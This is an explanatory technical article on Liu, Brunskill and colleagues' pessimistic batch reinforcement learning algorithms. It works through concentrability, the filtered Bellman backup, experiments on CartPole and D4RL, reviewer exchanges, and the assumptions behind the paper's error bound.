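# Emma Brunskill and co-authors on pessimistic batch reinforcement learning without full exploration

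## Learning a policy from past records, and what the records must cover

Batch, or offline, reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed set of records of past decisions and their outcomes. The algorithm cannot try an action and see what happens. The approach suits medicine and education, where hospitals and schools have large archives of such records, and where an unproven decision rule would have to be tested on real patients or pupils.

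In 2020 Yao Liu and Emma Brunskill of Stanford University, with Adith Swaminathan and Alekh Agarwal of Microsoft Research, published *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper addresses the problem that most archives contain many examples of some decisions and few or none of others. Its algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it assigns a low value to whatever the records hardly contain, so that the learned decision rule avoids it. On her home page, Brunskill says her goal is AI systems that "learn from few samples to robustly make good decisions", motivated by healthcare and education. In a longer research statement, she points out that most recent work in reinforcement learning relies on good simulators and millions of easily run trials. People who treat advanced liver cancer or train computer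 technicians don't have either of these.

### States, actions and values

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a convenient example because doctors treat it through a series of decisions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) set up the problem using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, a doctor decides how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. The *state* summarizes the patient's condition at that moment, using 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is one of 25 dose combinations, five levels of fluid by five of vasopressor. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome. It is zero at every step until the last, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if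 the patient dies. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section scores survival as 100 and death as 0. Liu and colleagues also use values that never fall below zero.

A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a survival score of 100 thirteen steps from now, about the average length of these patients' records, counts for 100 × 0.95¹³, or roughly 51. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The *Q-value* of a state and an action, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Anyone who knew the best policy's Q-values could treat patients well by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

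This framework is a Markov decision process, so the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The learned policy therefore depends heavily on how the patient's condition is summarized as a state. When Gottesman and colleagues reduced each patient's measurements to one of 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering from different random starts, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only about 26% of treatment choices. Batch reinforcement learning theory mostly assumes that the state is adequate.

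Algorithms compute Q-values with the *Bellman backup*. Suppose a patient in state s receives a moderate dose, earns no reward yet, and four hours later is in state s′, where the best available action has an estimated value of 60. The backup sets the value of the moderate dose to 0 + 0.95 × 60 = 57. In general the new value is

r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where E averages over the states that may come next. The maximum expresses the assumption that the best-looking action follows. To evaluate one particular policy, the backup uses the average over that policy's own choices in place of the maximum: if the policy splits evenly between actions worth 60 and 40, the new value is 0.95 × 50 = 47.5.

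### Fitting Q-values to a fixed dataset

Nobody can apply these formulas directly to hospital records, because the true probabilities of the next state are unknown and there are far too many possible states for a table with one entry each. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) describes fitted Q iteration, which turns the task into a series of ordinary regressions. Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The algorithm begins with a Q-function that is zero everywhere. In round one, the target for each record is its reward, so the regression learns which final doses preceded survival. In round two, the target is the reward plus γ times the highest round-one value in the next state, and a new regression fits those targets. The second-to-last decision now receives credit for survival, and each further round extends that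 credit one decision further back. After the last round, the policy chooses the action with the highest fitted value in each state. Because regression generalises, a patient who matches nobody on record gets values based on similar patients.

Fitted policy iteration evaluates and improves a policy in separate steps. It holds an initial policy fixed and repeats the regressions until the Q-values settle, using targets that average over that policy's choices. It then switches to a policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and repeats both steps.

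### Lucky records

Both algorithms take a maximum over estimates, so they can choose a worse action when its estimate rests on few records. Suppose 200 patients are in the same state. Doctors gave 198 of them treatment A, which has a true survival rate of 70%, and gave the other two treatment B, which has a true survival rate of 40%. The estimate for A will be close to 70%. The estimate for B can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and it will be 100% with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When it is 100%, the learned policy gives the next patient B, which lowers the chance of survival by 30 percentage points. This kind of error becomes more likely with more options. If the other 24 dose combinations all had a true survival rate of 40% and doctors had tried each on two patients, at least one combination would have an estimate of 100% with probability 1 − 0.84²⁴, which is over 98%.

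Each survival rate in this example is right on average, so the upward error comes entirely from selecting the largest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) makes the general point that estimation errors of any kind, whether from noisy outcomes or from the regression itself, can push the maximum above the true value. The backup then spreads the error to earlier decisions. A decision that leads to this state should have a value of 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, but the backup gives it 0.95 × 100 = 95, and the decisions before it are overestimated in turn. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same spread of error in Q-learning, the online relative of fitted Q iteration.

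An algorithm that could treat new patients would soon correct the mistake, because it would prescribe B, more patients would die, and the estimate would fall. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimation can be useful online because it directs data collection towards uncertain actions. In the batch setting no new records arrive, so the estimate stays at 100% however many rounds the algorithm runs. To isolate the effect of acting, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained two copies of the same algorithm on identical data to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Only one copy moved the robot and so generated the data. The copy that never acted did much worse in every trial.

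Gottesman and colleagues found a clinical example of this problem in sepsis records, where a standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithm assigned low values to the well-documented aggressive treatments and a higher value to minimal treatment, which was almost undocumented for these patients.

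### What concentrability asks for

Theorists usually kept this failure out of their proofs by assumption. Write μ(s, a) for the behaviour distribution, that is, how often each state-action pair occurs in the process that produced the data. *Concentrability* is the assumption that there is a finite number C with

ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state s and action a,

where ν can be the distribution of state-action pairs that any policy whatever produces after any number of steps, including policies that change their rule as they go. No possible policy, in other words, visits any pair more than C times as often as the data do. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition to Rémi Munos in 2003. They prove that, given a suitable class of Q-functions, fitted Q iteration finds a near-optimal policy from a number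 of records proportional to C.

The proof needs data that cover every policy, including terrible ones. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace this requirement to two errors that can make the learned policy worse than the best one. The fitted Q-function can undervalue what the best policy does, or overvalue what the learned policy does. Data that cover the best policy keep the undervaluation small. The overvaluation depends on where the learned policy goes, which nobody knows before running the algorithm, so the proof assumes the data cover everywhere it might go.

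A two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, shows how strict this requirement is. Liu and colleagues give the example without figures, so the ones here come from the 200 patients. Treatment B makes up 1% of the data. A policy that always picks B has a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100, so C must be at least 100. A policy that always picks A has a ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Coverage of A, the good treatment, is therefore almost as good as it can be, but the number of records the guarantee requires still grows with C.

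This ratio can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose doctors make ten such choices independently, picking the bad option 1% of the time, and the state includes the patient's treatment history. Ten bad choices in a row then occur in the data with probability 0.01¹⁰, while a policy that always makes the bad choice produces that history every time, so the ratio is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. For ten good choices in a row, it is 1/0.99¹⁰, about 1.1. If every patient instead returned to an identical state after each dose, with no trace of earlier ones, the ratio for a state-action pair would stay at 100, and only the ratio for the whole sequence would multiply. Earlier treatment does affect real patients, so matching records quickly become scarce. Brunskill illustrated this in a talk at Georgia Tech with a figure from colleagues. Once the records had to match a proposed policy on both mechanical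 ventilation and sedation, perhaps 15 patients were left, and 5 or 6 remained after the decision on vasopressors.

Better data collection cannot always make C small. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own end point. With the sepsis problem's 25 actions and 13 decisions, such a tree has 25¹³ end points, about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. In any dataset, at least one end point gets no more than an equal share of the data, so C is at least 25¹³. They also describe easier cases, such as a game whose many screen images all come from a small number of underlying positions. For such a game, there is always a dataset for which C is no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions.

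### The physician's records, and a weaker requirement

Medical records rarely cover every decision. Liu and colleagues consider records of physicians' past choices and patients' outcomes. For many conditions, decisions with a poor prognosis are very rare in these records or absent from them. Where a decision is absent, μ is zero, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The same records may still contain thousands of examples of how a good physician treats patients. Because competent doctors avoid bad treatments, their data have a worse C than careless doctors' data would, even though their decisions are better to learn from.

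*Single-policy coverage* requires only that the ratio stay bounded for one good policy. The records of the 200 patients easily meet this condition, with a bound of 1.01. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for problems with a finite number of states, a near-optimal policy can be learned from a number of records proportional to the optimal policy's own ratio.

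The weaker requirement is enough only if the algorithms are modified. Unmodified fitted Q iteration on the 200 patients still selects B whenever both of B's patients happen to survive, however well the data cover A. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own bandit example, where standard methods can return a low-value policy with little supporting data because its estimate has high variance. They conclude that concentrability captures a real weakness of those methods. Some algorithms that collect data as they learn have guarantees that depend only on the optimal policy's ratio, but those guarantees do not carry over easily to a setting where no later data can reveal a wrong estimate.

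Brunskill and her co-authors add a filter that assigns no value to state-action pairs that rarely appear in the data. Their theorem compares the resulting policy with every policy that seldom reaches such pairs. The result should be close to optimal if the data cover an optimal policy well. Otherwise, the goal is the best policy that the data support.

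## How the pessimistic update works and how it was tested

The filter starts from an estimate, written μ̂(s, a), of how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. When there are few enough states to list, the estimate is a count: the number of records of that pair divided by n, the total number of records. Liu and colleagues then choose a threshold b and define

ζ(s, a) = 1 if μ̂(s, a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise.

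Multiplying a Q-value by ζ leaves a well-recorded pair alone and sets a rare one to zero. The filtered Bellman backup uses this product in place of the plain Q-value:

r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of ζ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′) ].

Suppose a dataset has n = 10,000 records and b = 10/n, so a pair needs at least ten records to pass the filter. A decision earns no immediate reward and leads to a state with two actions. Action A has an estimated value of 5, from 400 records, and action B has an estimated value of 9, from only 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ordinary backup uses B and values the decision at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The filtered backup counts B as zero, so it uses A and values the decision at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The filter discards a good option if B really is worth 9, but if the three records made B look better than it is, the filter stops that error from spreading to earlier decisions.

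### The two algorithms

Pessimistic Q Iteration (PQI) is fitted Q iteration with the filter added in two places. Its inputs are the records, a class of Q-functions to choose from (everything a particular neural network can represent, for instance), the estimate μ̂ and the threshold b. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute each record's target as in fitted Q iteration, but with the highest filtered value in the next state in place of the plain one.
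2. Fit a Q-function from the class to these targets by least squares.
3. Set the policy to take the action with the highest filtered value in each state.

PQI returns the policy from the last round. The filter in step 3 is necessary because the three records of B stay in the regression, so the fitted Q-function can still give B a value near 9. Without the filter, the policy would then choose B in that state.

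Pessimistic Policy Iteration (PPI) adds the filter to fitted policy iteration, and also needs a class of policies to choose from. The regression targets for evaluating the current policy π become

r + γ × the sum over a′ of π(a′|s′) ζ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′).

After evaluating π, PPI switches to the policy in the class with the highest average filtered value over the states in the data. For a policy that splits evenly between A and B, the filtered target is 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0) = 2.25, compared with an ordinary target of 6.3. B adds nothing to the filtered target, so the next improvement step moves B's half of the probability to A.

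Both algorithms avoid rare states as well as rare actions. If no action in a state has enough records, the state is valued at zero, which lowers the value of decisions that lead there. A policy that ends up in such a state anyway has no guidance, because the actions there are all valued at zero. In their July 2020 preprint, Liu and colleagues called the two algorithms MBS-QI and MBS-PI, for "marginalized behavior supported".

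### When zero is not the worst case

Zero is pessimistic only if no value can be lower, and Liu and colleagues assume that all values lie between 0 and some maximum. NeurIPS Reviewer 3 asked whether negative rewards would be a limitation. They would, because the filter can then raise the value of an action with little data instead of lowering it. Suppose A is worth −5 and B, with its three records, is worth −9. The filter raises B to zero, so the algorithm chooses B over A despite having less data on it.

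The sepsis records from the previous section would cause this problem under their original scoring, in which death earns a negative reward. For the sickest patients, the well-documented aggressive treatments could have negative values. Minimal treatment, which doctors almost never gave them, would count as zero and look better. In reply, the authors suggested replacing zero with the lowest possible value, if it is known. If death scores −100 and nothing scores lower, a rare treatment should count as −100. The published algorithms still use zero and keep the assumption that goes with it.

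### Choosing the threshold

The algorithms become ordinary fitted Q iteration and fitted policy iteration when b = 0, because every pair passes. If b is very large, no pair passes and the policy never changes. For problems with countable states, Liu and colleagues suggest b = n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of records the user thinks a reliable estimate needs. For continuous states, they suggest setting b to a low percentile of μ̂, which removes only the rarest outliers.

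They also describe a check after training, which averages ζ(s, π(s)) over the states in the data. This gives the share of recorded states in which the new policy picks an action that passes the filter. If the share is too small, the filter has blocked too much, and the user should lower the threshold b and train again. The check can only detect a threshold that is too high, because at b = 0 the share is 100% for any policy. For avoiding a threshold that is too low, an appendix to the preprint gives a rule of thumb, which is to use the largest threshold that still keeps a significant fraction of the state-action pairs. The user must decide how large a fraction is significant.

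### Rare actions and rare states

Earlier algorithms avoided actions with little data, but two of the best known measured this by how common an action was in its own state. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning. In BCQL, the version for countable states, the Q-learning update takes its maximum over only the actions that appear at least once in the data for the next state. The neural-network version, BCQ, trains a model to propose actions like those in the data for a given state, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q-value.

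Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) introduced a similar algorithm, BEAR, in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Their analysis allows only policies that never take an action whose probability in that state was below a threshold ε when the data were collected. For countable states, Liu and colleagues treat BEAR as BCQL with a threshold above zero.

SPIBB, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) describe in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, counts state-action pairs as PQI does but treats rare pairs differently. When a pair has too few records, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action and optimises only over the remaining actions. The backup still includes the rare pairs' Q-values, weighted by those probabilities. SPIBB does not replace these values with zero, so negative rewards cause no problem.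 It assumes that the old policy is known, which is reasonable for a company improving its own software. The exact policy that doctors follow when prescribing is unknown, so Liu and colleagues tested SPIBB with a policy estimated from the data.

A change to the earlier example shows how these methods differ. Suppose the next state has only 4 records instead of 403, one of A and three of B. The estimated values are still 5 and 9. The table gives the resulting targets with an action threshold of 5% for BCQL and a minimum of ten records for SPIBB and PQI.

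| Method | Next state has 403 records | Next state has 4 records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitted Q iteration | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| BCQL with a 5% action threshold | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SPIBB with an estimated policy | 4.53 | 7.2 |
| PQI | 4.5 | 0 |

In the common state, B makes up less than 1% of the choices, and all three modified methods largely ignore it. In the rare state, B makes up 75% of the choices and easily passes the action filter. Only PQI rejects this state, while SPIBB copies the 75% and so relies on the same few records for both the policy and the Q-values.

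BCQ has some protection against unfamiliar states that the table leaves out. It trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which Fujimoto and colleagues intended as a penalty on such states. But the penalty depends on the two networks disagreeing, and BCQ never estimates how often a state occurs.

### Two small test problems

Liu and colleagues built two small problems to show these failures. They ran every algorithm 100 times at each of several sample sizes, with b = 10/n, and recorded how often each algorithm found the best policy.

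In one problem, a rare transition leads to a state that the data seldom contain. SPIBB, following its estimated policy, did worse for a while as the dataset grew. As an illustration, if the transition happens once in 1,000 records, a dataset of 100 will probably not contain it, so it cannot mislead the algorithm. A dataset of 1,000 will contain it about once, and a single lucky reward can then mislead the algorithm. A dataset of 100,000 will contain it about 100 times, which is enough for a sound estimate. PQI and PPI ignore the transition until it has ten records, so they avoid this problem at intermediate dataset sizes.

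The other problem is a combination lock, in which reaching the far end takes a sequence of ten particular choices. If, for example, the policy that collected the data makes each correct choice with probability 0.5, all ten happen in 0.5¹⁰ of episodes, or about 1 in 1,024. Yet each action has probability 0.5 in its state, so it passes any sensible action filter. BCQL therefore accepts value estimates for the end of the lock that are based on one or two visits, and passes them back through ten steps that all look well supported. Kumar and colleagues' own error bound reflects the same weakness, because it grows as the rarest state their policies can reach becomes rarer.

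PQI and PPI found the best policy in both problems. The data covered that policy each time, which suits a pessimistic method. If opening the lock had been the best policy, a filter requiring ten records would have excluded the last step until the data contained roughly 10,000 episodes.

### CartPole

Liu and colleagues next used CartPole, a standard task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. They divided the cart's and pole's measurements into 10,000 discrete states so that they could still estimate frequencies by counting. They collected 10,000 transitions, or single steps of experience, using a nearly optimal policy with some of its actions replaced by random ones. They tried nine noise levels, from 10% to 90% random actions, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

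PQI was the only method that was better than or close to both ordinary Q iteration and behaviour cloning (simple imitation of the data) at every noise level. With its best threshold it came first at eight of the nine levels, although at most thresholds it tied with SPIBB. The preprint claimed that PQI was always better than behaviour cloning. Reviewer 3 pointed out that cloning seemed to do better at some low noise levels, and the published wording is more careful.

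Reviewer 2 suspected that the authors had tried more thresholds for their own algorithm, PQI, than for its rivals. They replied that they had used the same range for PQI and SPIBB, and that a separate study of b had probably misled the reviewer. They then repeated the comparison with more thresholds for the rivals. The published results use five for SPIBB, four for BCQL and three for PQI. The curves barely changed, which is a good answer to the complaint about fairness.

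Every method's score comes from the threshold that performed best in the simulator, but a hospital cannot choose the threshold b by trying several policies on patients. In *D4RL*, a collection of datasets and tasks for comparing offline algorithms, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) warn that such tuning leads to overly optimistic expectations.

### From counting to neural networks

Counting doesn't work when states are continuous, because almost no state occurs twice. Pessimistic Q Learning (PQL, or MBS-QL in the preprint) therefore adds a filter to BCQ, whose action model already limits the choice to likely actions. PQL trains a second model, a variational autoencoder, on the states alone. This is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and it gives each state a score for roughly how typical it is. States in the lowest 2% contribute no future value to the backup.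 Reviewer 3 had asked about a softer cutoff, and in practice PQL uses a slightly smoothed one. The weight rises steeply but continuously from 0 to 1 around the threshold.

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues tested this algorithm on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Following the BCQ paper's method, they collected 100,000 transitions from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Over five seeds, BCQ learned a good policy and then lost it as training continued. MBS-QL did not collapse in this way, which they attributed to the state filter.

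The two algorithms also had different limits on how far they could adjust a proposed action, 0.1 for MBS-QL and 0.05 for BCQ. An appendix reports results for both at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. MBS-QL did better at all three limits, so the difference in limits does not explain the gap.

Reviewer 2 raised a more serious objection, that BCQ scored around 1,000 in this test but around 2,500 in what looked like the same test in the BCQ paper. The authors replied that they had used the original code and settings but trained for longer, and that BCQ's performance fell sharply after 300,000 steps. They also pointed to similar BCQ scores in D4RL, on a different Hopper dataset. The reviewer was not satisfied, because even the best BCQ results in the new test barely passed 1,500, while the low end of the original range was about 2,000. Neither side mentioned that the original test used Hopper-v1 and the new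 one Hopper-v3, which may or may not matter. The reviewer still raised the paper's score to 7, mainly because the authors agreed to present the experiments as a proof of concept and put more weight on the theory.

### The D4RL results

Reviewers 2 and 3 wanted tests in more environments than CartPole and Hopper. The NeurIPS version replaces the old Hopper test with three D4RL tasks: Hopper and two simulated two-legged robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each task, Fu and colleagues trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, stopped training early, and recorded a million steps of the resulting policy. Scores run from 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert.

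| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQL | 38.4 | 75.2 | 68.1 |
| BCQ | 40.7 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| BEAR | 38.6 | 47.6 | 33.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.1 | 29.0 | 6.6 |
| SAC, trained offline | −4.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

PQL beats BCQ by large margins on Hopper (about 21 points) and Walker2d (about 15), but on HalfCheetah it scores 2.3 points below BCQ and 0.2 below BEAR. Liu and colleagues introduce their experiments by saying that their algorithms return policies "better than any baseline batch RL algorithm", which is not true of PQL on HalfCheetah. When they discuss the results, they say only that PQL is close to earlier methods on that task. Zero is also not the lowest possible value on HalfCheetah, since Kumar and colleagues report negative returns there for a standard algorithm. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this affected PQL.

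The PQL scores are averages over five seeds, with no measure of spread, and the scores for the other methods come from D4RL's own evaluations. The BEAR scores predate an improved version of BEAR's code. In the code that Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues released, the commands for HalfCheetah and Walker2d also set a noise option to zero, while the Hopper command leaves it at its default, so PQL's settings varied somewhat from task to task.

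It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from the filter, because PQL's backup differs from BCQ's and that could affect the scores too. BCQ trains a separate network to adjust the proposed actions and uses the adjusted actions in its backup. PQL is a form of Q-learning, so its backup takes the maximum over a larger sample of actions drawn directly from the action model. Running PQL without the state filter would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues did not report such a run.

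The missing comparison matters because Reviewer 1 doubted that a state filter should help on these tasks at all. The data consist of whole trajectories, and the robots' dynamics are deterministic, so each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state. A state on a recorded trajectory should then be about as common as the one before it, and filtering on states and actions should do little more than filtering on actions alone. The authors replied that many state-action pairs can lead to the same state, and that their combination lock is deterministic too.

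The lock is a counterexample to the general claim. Each state in it is half as common as the one before, a small difference at any single step, but after ten steps the state is about a thousand times rarer than the start. The lock does not show whether anything similar happens on Hopper or Walker2d. The reviewer had asked for a test with random dynamics, where rare states arise more easily. D4RL offers little testing of this kind. Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment, which they say occurs in healthcare, among the properties their benchmark does not explore in depth.

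## What the theorem guarantees and what it assumes

Theorem 1 compares PPI's policy with every supported policy, meaning one that rarely reaches state-action pairs the filter removes. With high probability, PPI's policy falls short of the best supported policy by at most the sum of the errors from having too few records, using Q-function and policy classes that are too limited, misjudging how common each pair is, stopping the iterations early, and the comparison policy's visits to filtered pairs.

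To put this in symbols, write v(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π, V for the largest possible value, π̂ for PPI's policy and π̃ for any supported policy. F is the class of Q-functions and Π the class of policies, both finite, and L stands for ln(|F||Π|/δ). Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the shortfall v(π̃) − v(π̂) is no larger than the sum of these terms:

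| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Limited sample | c C V √(L/n) / (1−γ)³ |
| Limited function classes | 8C√ε_F / (1−γ)³ + 2Cε_Π / (1−γ)² |
| Density estimate | 6CVε_μ / (1−γ)³ |
| Unfinished iteration | 3γ^(K−1)V / (1−γ)² |
| Leaving the supported region | Vε_ζ / (1−γ) |

The NeurIPS version doesn't give a value for the constant c, but the proof in the July 2020 preprint gives about 47. In the second row, ε_F is the mean squared error that remains when F is used to represent a filtered backup, and ε_Π is the average value lost because Π may lack a policy that takes the best surviving action everywhere. The density error ε_μ is the total variation distance between μ̂ and μ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of pairs. K is the number of regression rounds per policy evaluation. With γ = 0.9, 100 rounds bring the fourth term below 1% of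 V.

The last term depends on ε_ζ, the discounted share of steps that a supported policy may spend at filtered pairs. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of being at such a pair at each step. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Each visit can reduce the return by at most V, the maximum value, so the term equals 0.1V.

### Where C comes from

C replaces the concentrability constant in older proofs. It equals U/b, where b is the threshold and U is the highest probability (or density) with which any policy can visit any state-action pair at any step. Every pair that passes the threshold has an estimated frequency of at least b, so no policy can visit it at more than U/b times that frequency. The user chooses b, so this ratio is finite even when the data omit some actions entirely.

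For the 200 patients, the concentrability constant was at least 100. A threshold of 0.05 removes treatment B. With U = 1, which is always large enough when states and actions are countable, C is 20.

### The proof

The proof uses an auxiliary problem, which the algorithm never has to build. It is the original problem with one extra action in every state, which leads to an end state where the reward is always zero. Any policy has a counterpart in the auxiliary problem that takes the extra action whenever the policy would take a filtered-out action.

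The filtered backup computes the counterpart's true value. In the earlier example, a policy splits evenly between A, worth 5, and the filtered action B. Its counterpart takes A half the time and otherwise goes to the end state, so its average value is 2.5. Discounting by 0.9 gives 2.25, the filtered target from the previous section.

Because values are never negative, a policy is worth at least as much in the original problem as its counterpart is in the auxiliary one. A supported policy loses at most Vε_ζ/(1−γ) when replaced by its counterpart. Liu and colleagues therefore only have to compare the counterparts of the learned policy and the supported policy, neither of which takes filtered actions. Only errors at unfiltered pairs then matter, and there the ratio U/b converts an average error over the data into an average error over any policy's visits. Regression errors build up over future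 steps, then over the comparison of successive policies, and then over the rounds of improvement, with each stage contributing one factor of 1/(1−γ).

### Two corollaries, and the weaker bound for PQI

Corollary 1 covers the case where the data support an optimal policy. If that policy spends only a fraction ε of its time on state-action pairs whose true frequency is 2b or less, PPI comes close to the optimal value, and ε_ζ in the bound becomes ε + Cε_μ. The factor of two leaves room for estimation error, since a pair with a true frequency above 2b fails the filter only if its estimate is off by more than b.

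Corollary 2 compares PPI's policy with the policy that produced the data, when there are finitely many states and actions. If b is no larger than the smallest nonzero frequency in the data distribution, PPI's policy is worse than that policy by at most an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n for fixed b. The corollary needs fewer assumptions because its proof constructs suitable function classes and bounds the density error by counting. The proof compares b with the true frequencies, although the filter uses estimated ones. Setting b below half the smallest nonzero frequency would fix this mismatch and change only the constants.

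PQI's bound has one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ) but includes an extra term, which measures how much the comparison policy's Q-values change under one filtered backup. Suppose a recorded decision leads to a state where the optimal policy's action is worth 60 but fails the filter, and the best surviving action is worth 40. The optimal policy's Q-value for that decision includes 0.9 × 60 = 54, while the filtered backup gives 0.9 × 40 = 36. This difference adds to the term even if the optimal policy never makes that decision, because the term averages over the data. More data need not reduce the term. Liu and colleagues say that it can often be negligible in practice, as in their two small problems. They used PQI and its neural-network relative PQL in the CartPole and D4RL experiments, and tested the algorithm whose bound lacks this term only on the small problems.

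### The bound in numbers

If U = 1, b = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and L = 20, with a million records, then C = 1,000, 1/(1−γ)³ = 1,000 and √(L/n) is about 0.0045. The first term is then about 4,500 times V with the constant c set to 1, and about 211,000 times V with the preprint's constant. No policy can fall short by more than V, so the bound gives no information here. Even with c = 1, reducing the term to a tenth of V would take 2 × 10¹⁵ records. L = 20 is also low, because at δ = 0.05 it allows only about 24 million combinations of a Q-function and a policy, far fewer than neural networks can represent.

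Theorem 1 does not prove convergence under the rule the authors recommend for countable states, b = n₀/n, which they followed in the two small problems. With b fixed, the first term of the error bound shrinks as 1/√n. But under this rule C equals Un/n₀, so C/√n = U√n/n₀, which grows with n. With a minimum of n₀ = 10 records per pair and U = 1, this factor is 10 for 10,000 records and 100 for a million.

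The algorithm should still converge in a small finite problem, because every pair that occurs in the data distribution eventually has many records. The proof doesn't show this because C is set as if each surviving pair were only just common enough to pass. The first term vanishes only if b shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Setting b = n^(−1/4) would work, but with a million records, each pair would need over 31,000 of them to pass.

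### Does concentrability come back?

Reviewer 1 asked what had replaced the concentrability constant. The reviewer noted that the bound has one more factor of 1/(1−γ) than a comparable result by Chen and Jiang, and suggested treating C/(1−γ) as the effective concentrability. In the published paper, Liu and colleagues say that the bound's dependence on C and on the horizon matches the standard analysis of policy iteration. They argue that C now follows from a setting and no longer has to hold for all policies.

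The extra horizon factor in PPI's bound comes from policy iteration, since PQI's bound has only two, as does Chen and Jiang's bound for fitted Q iteration. But Chen and Jiang's error grows only with the square root of the concentrability constant C. With C = 1,000, the other numbers as above, and the hidden constant again taken as 1, their bound is about 14 times V. This is also vacuous, but it is over 300 times smaller than PPI's. Theorem 1's advantage is that it still applies when concentrability is infinite.

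Unlike single-policy coverage, C also depends on how small the densities themselves are. Suppose an optimal policy spreads its visits evenly over 10,000 state-action pairs and the data come from that same policy. The density ratio is 1, the best possible value. Yet b must be below 1/10,000 to keep these pairs, so with U = 1, C is over 10,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they "pay an additional price on the size of densities".

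The reviewer also wondered whether capping Q-values at their maximum would remove the need for the concentrability assumption. Capping would not help the 200 patients, because an estimated survival rate of 100% for treatment B is already within the allowed range.

### Independent samples and bounded densities

Theorem 1 assumes that every record is an independent draw from μ, but real records come in sequences. When Reviewer 2 asked how this would affect the analysis, the authors replied that earlier theory makes the same assumption for simplicity, and that standard tools for dependent data could replace it. This seems plausible, though they did not carry it out. If a sepsis patient's 13 or so records carried no more information than one, the first term would grow by a factor of √13, or about 3.6.

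The limit U on densities causes no problem for countable states. For continuous states, Liu and colleagues show that U exists if the starting distribution, the transitions and the policies all have bounded densities. The robot tasks do not meet this condition because their dynamics are deterministic, which puts all the probability of the next state at one point. A deterministic policy over continuous actions fails the condition for the same reason. Liu and colleagues say that a filter based on density ratios would make U unnecessary but would have to change with every policy the algorithm considers.

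### The density estimate

The density error is multiplied by C and by three horizon factors. With C = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, its term is 6,000,000ε_μV, which stays under V only if ε_μ is below about 0.00000017. Estimating the density by counting gives a far larger error, typically around 0.06 with a million records and 20,000 equally common pairs, or about 50 records per pair.

Reviewer 2 doubted that a variational autoencoder could model the distribution of states and actions in a large environment from a dataset of reasonable size. The authors replied that ε_μ accounts for modelling error and that better estimators could be plugged into the method. Both points are correct, but PQL's filter uses a score for how typical a state is. The authors did not measure how far that score is from a true density, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for the D4RL experiments.

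### Completeness

Completeness is the assumption that F can represent the backup of any of its members. It is stronger than *realizability*, which requires only that F contain the optimal Q-function. Chen and Jiang point out that adding functions to a class never harms realizability but can destroy completeness, because the new functions' backups must be in the class too. They also show that when an algorithm groups states and gives each group a single value per action, completeness holds exactly when all states in a group have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each of the other groups. With the 100 clusters of sepsis patients, everyone in a cluster would need the same prospects under every dose.

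Theorem 1 requires the function class to be complete under the filtered backup, so a class that is complete at one filter threshold may not be complete at another. Incompleteness adds a term of 8C√ε_F/(1−γ)³ to the error bound, which does not shrink with more data.

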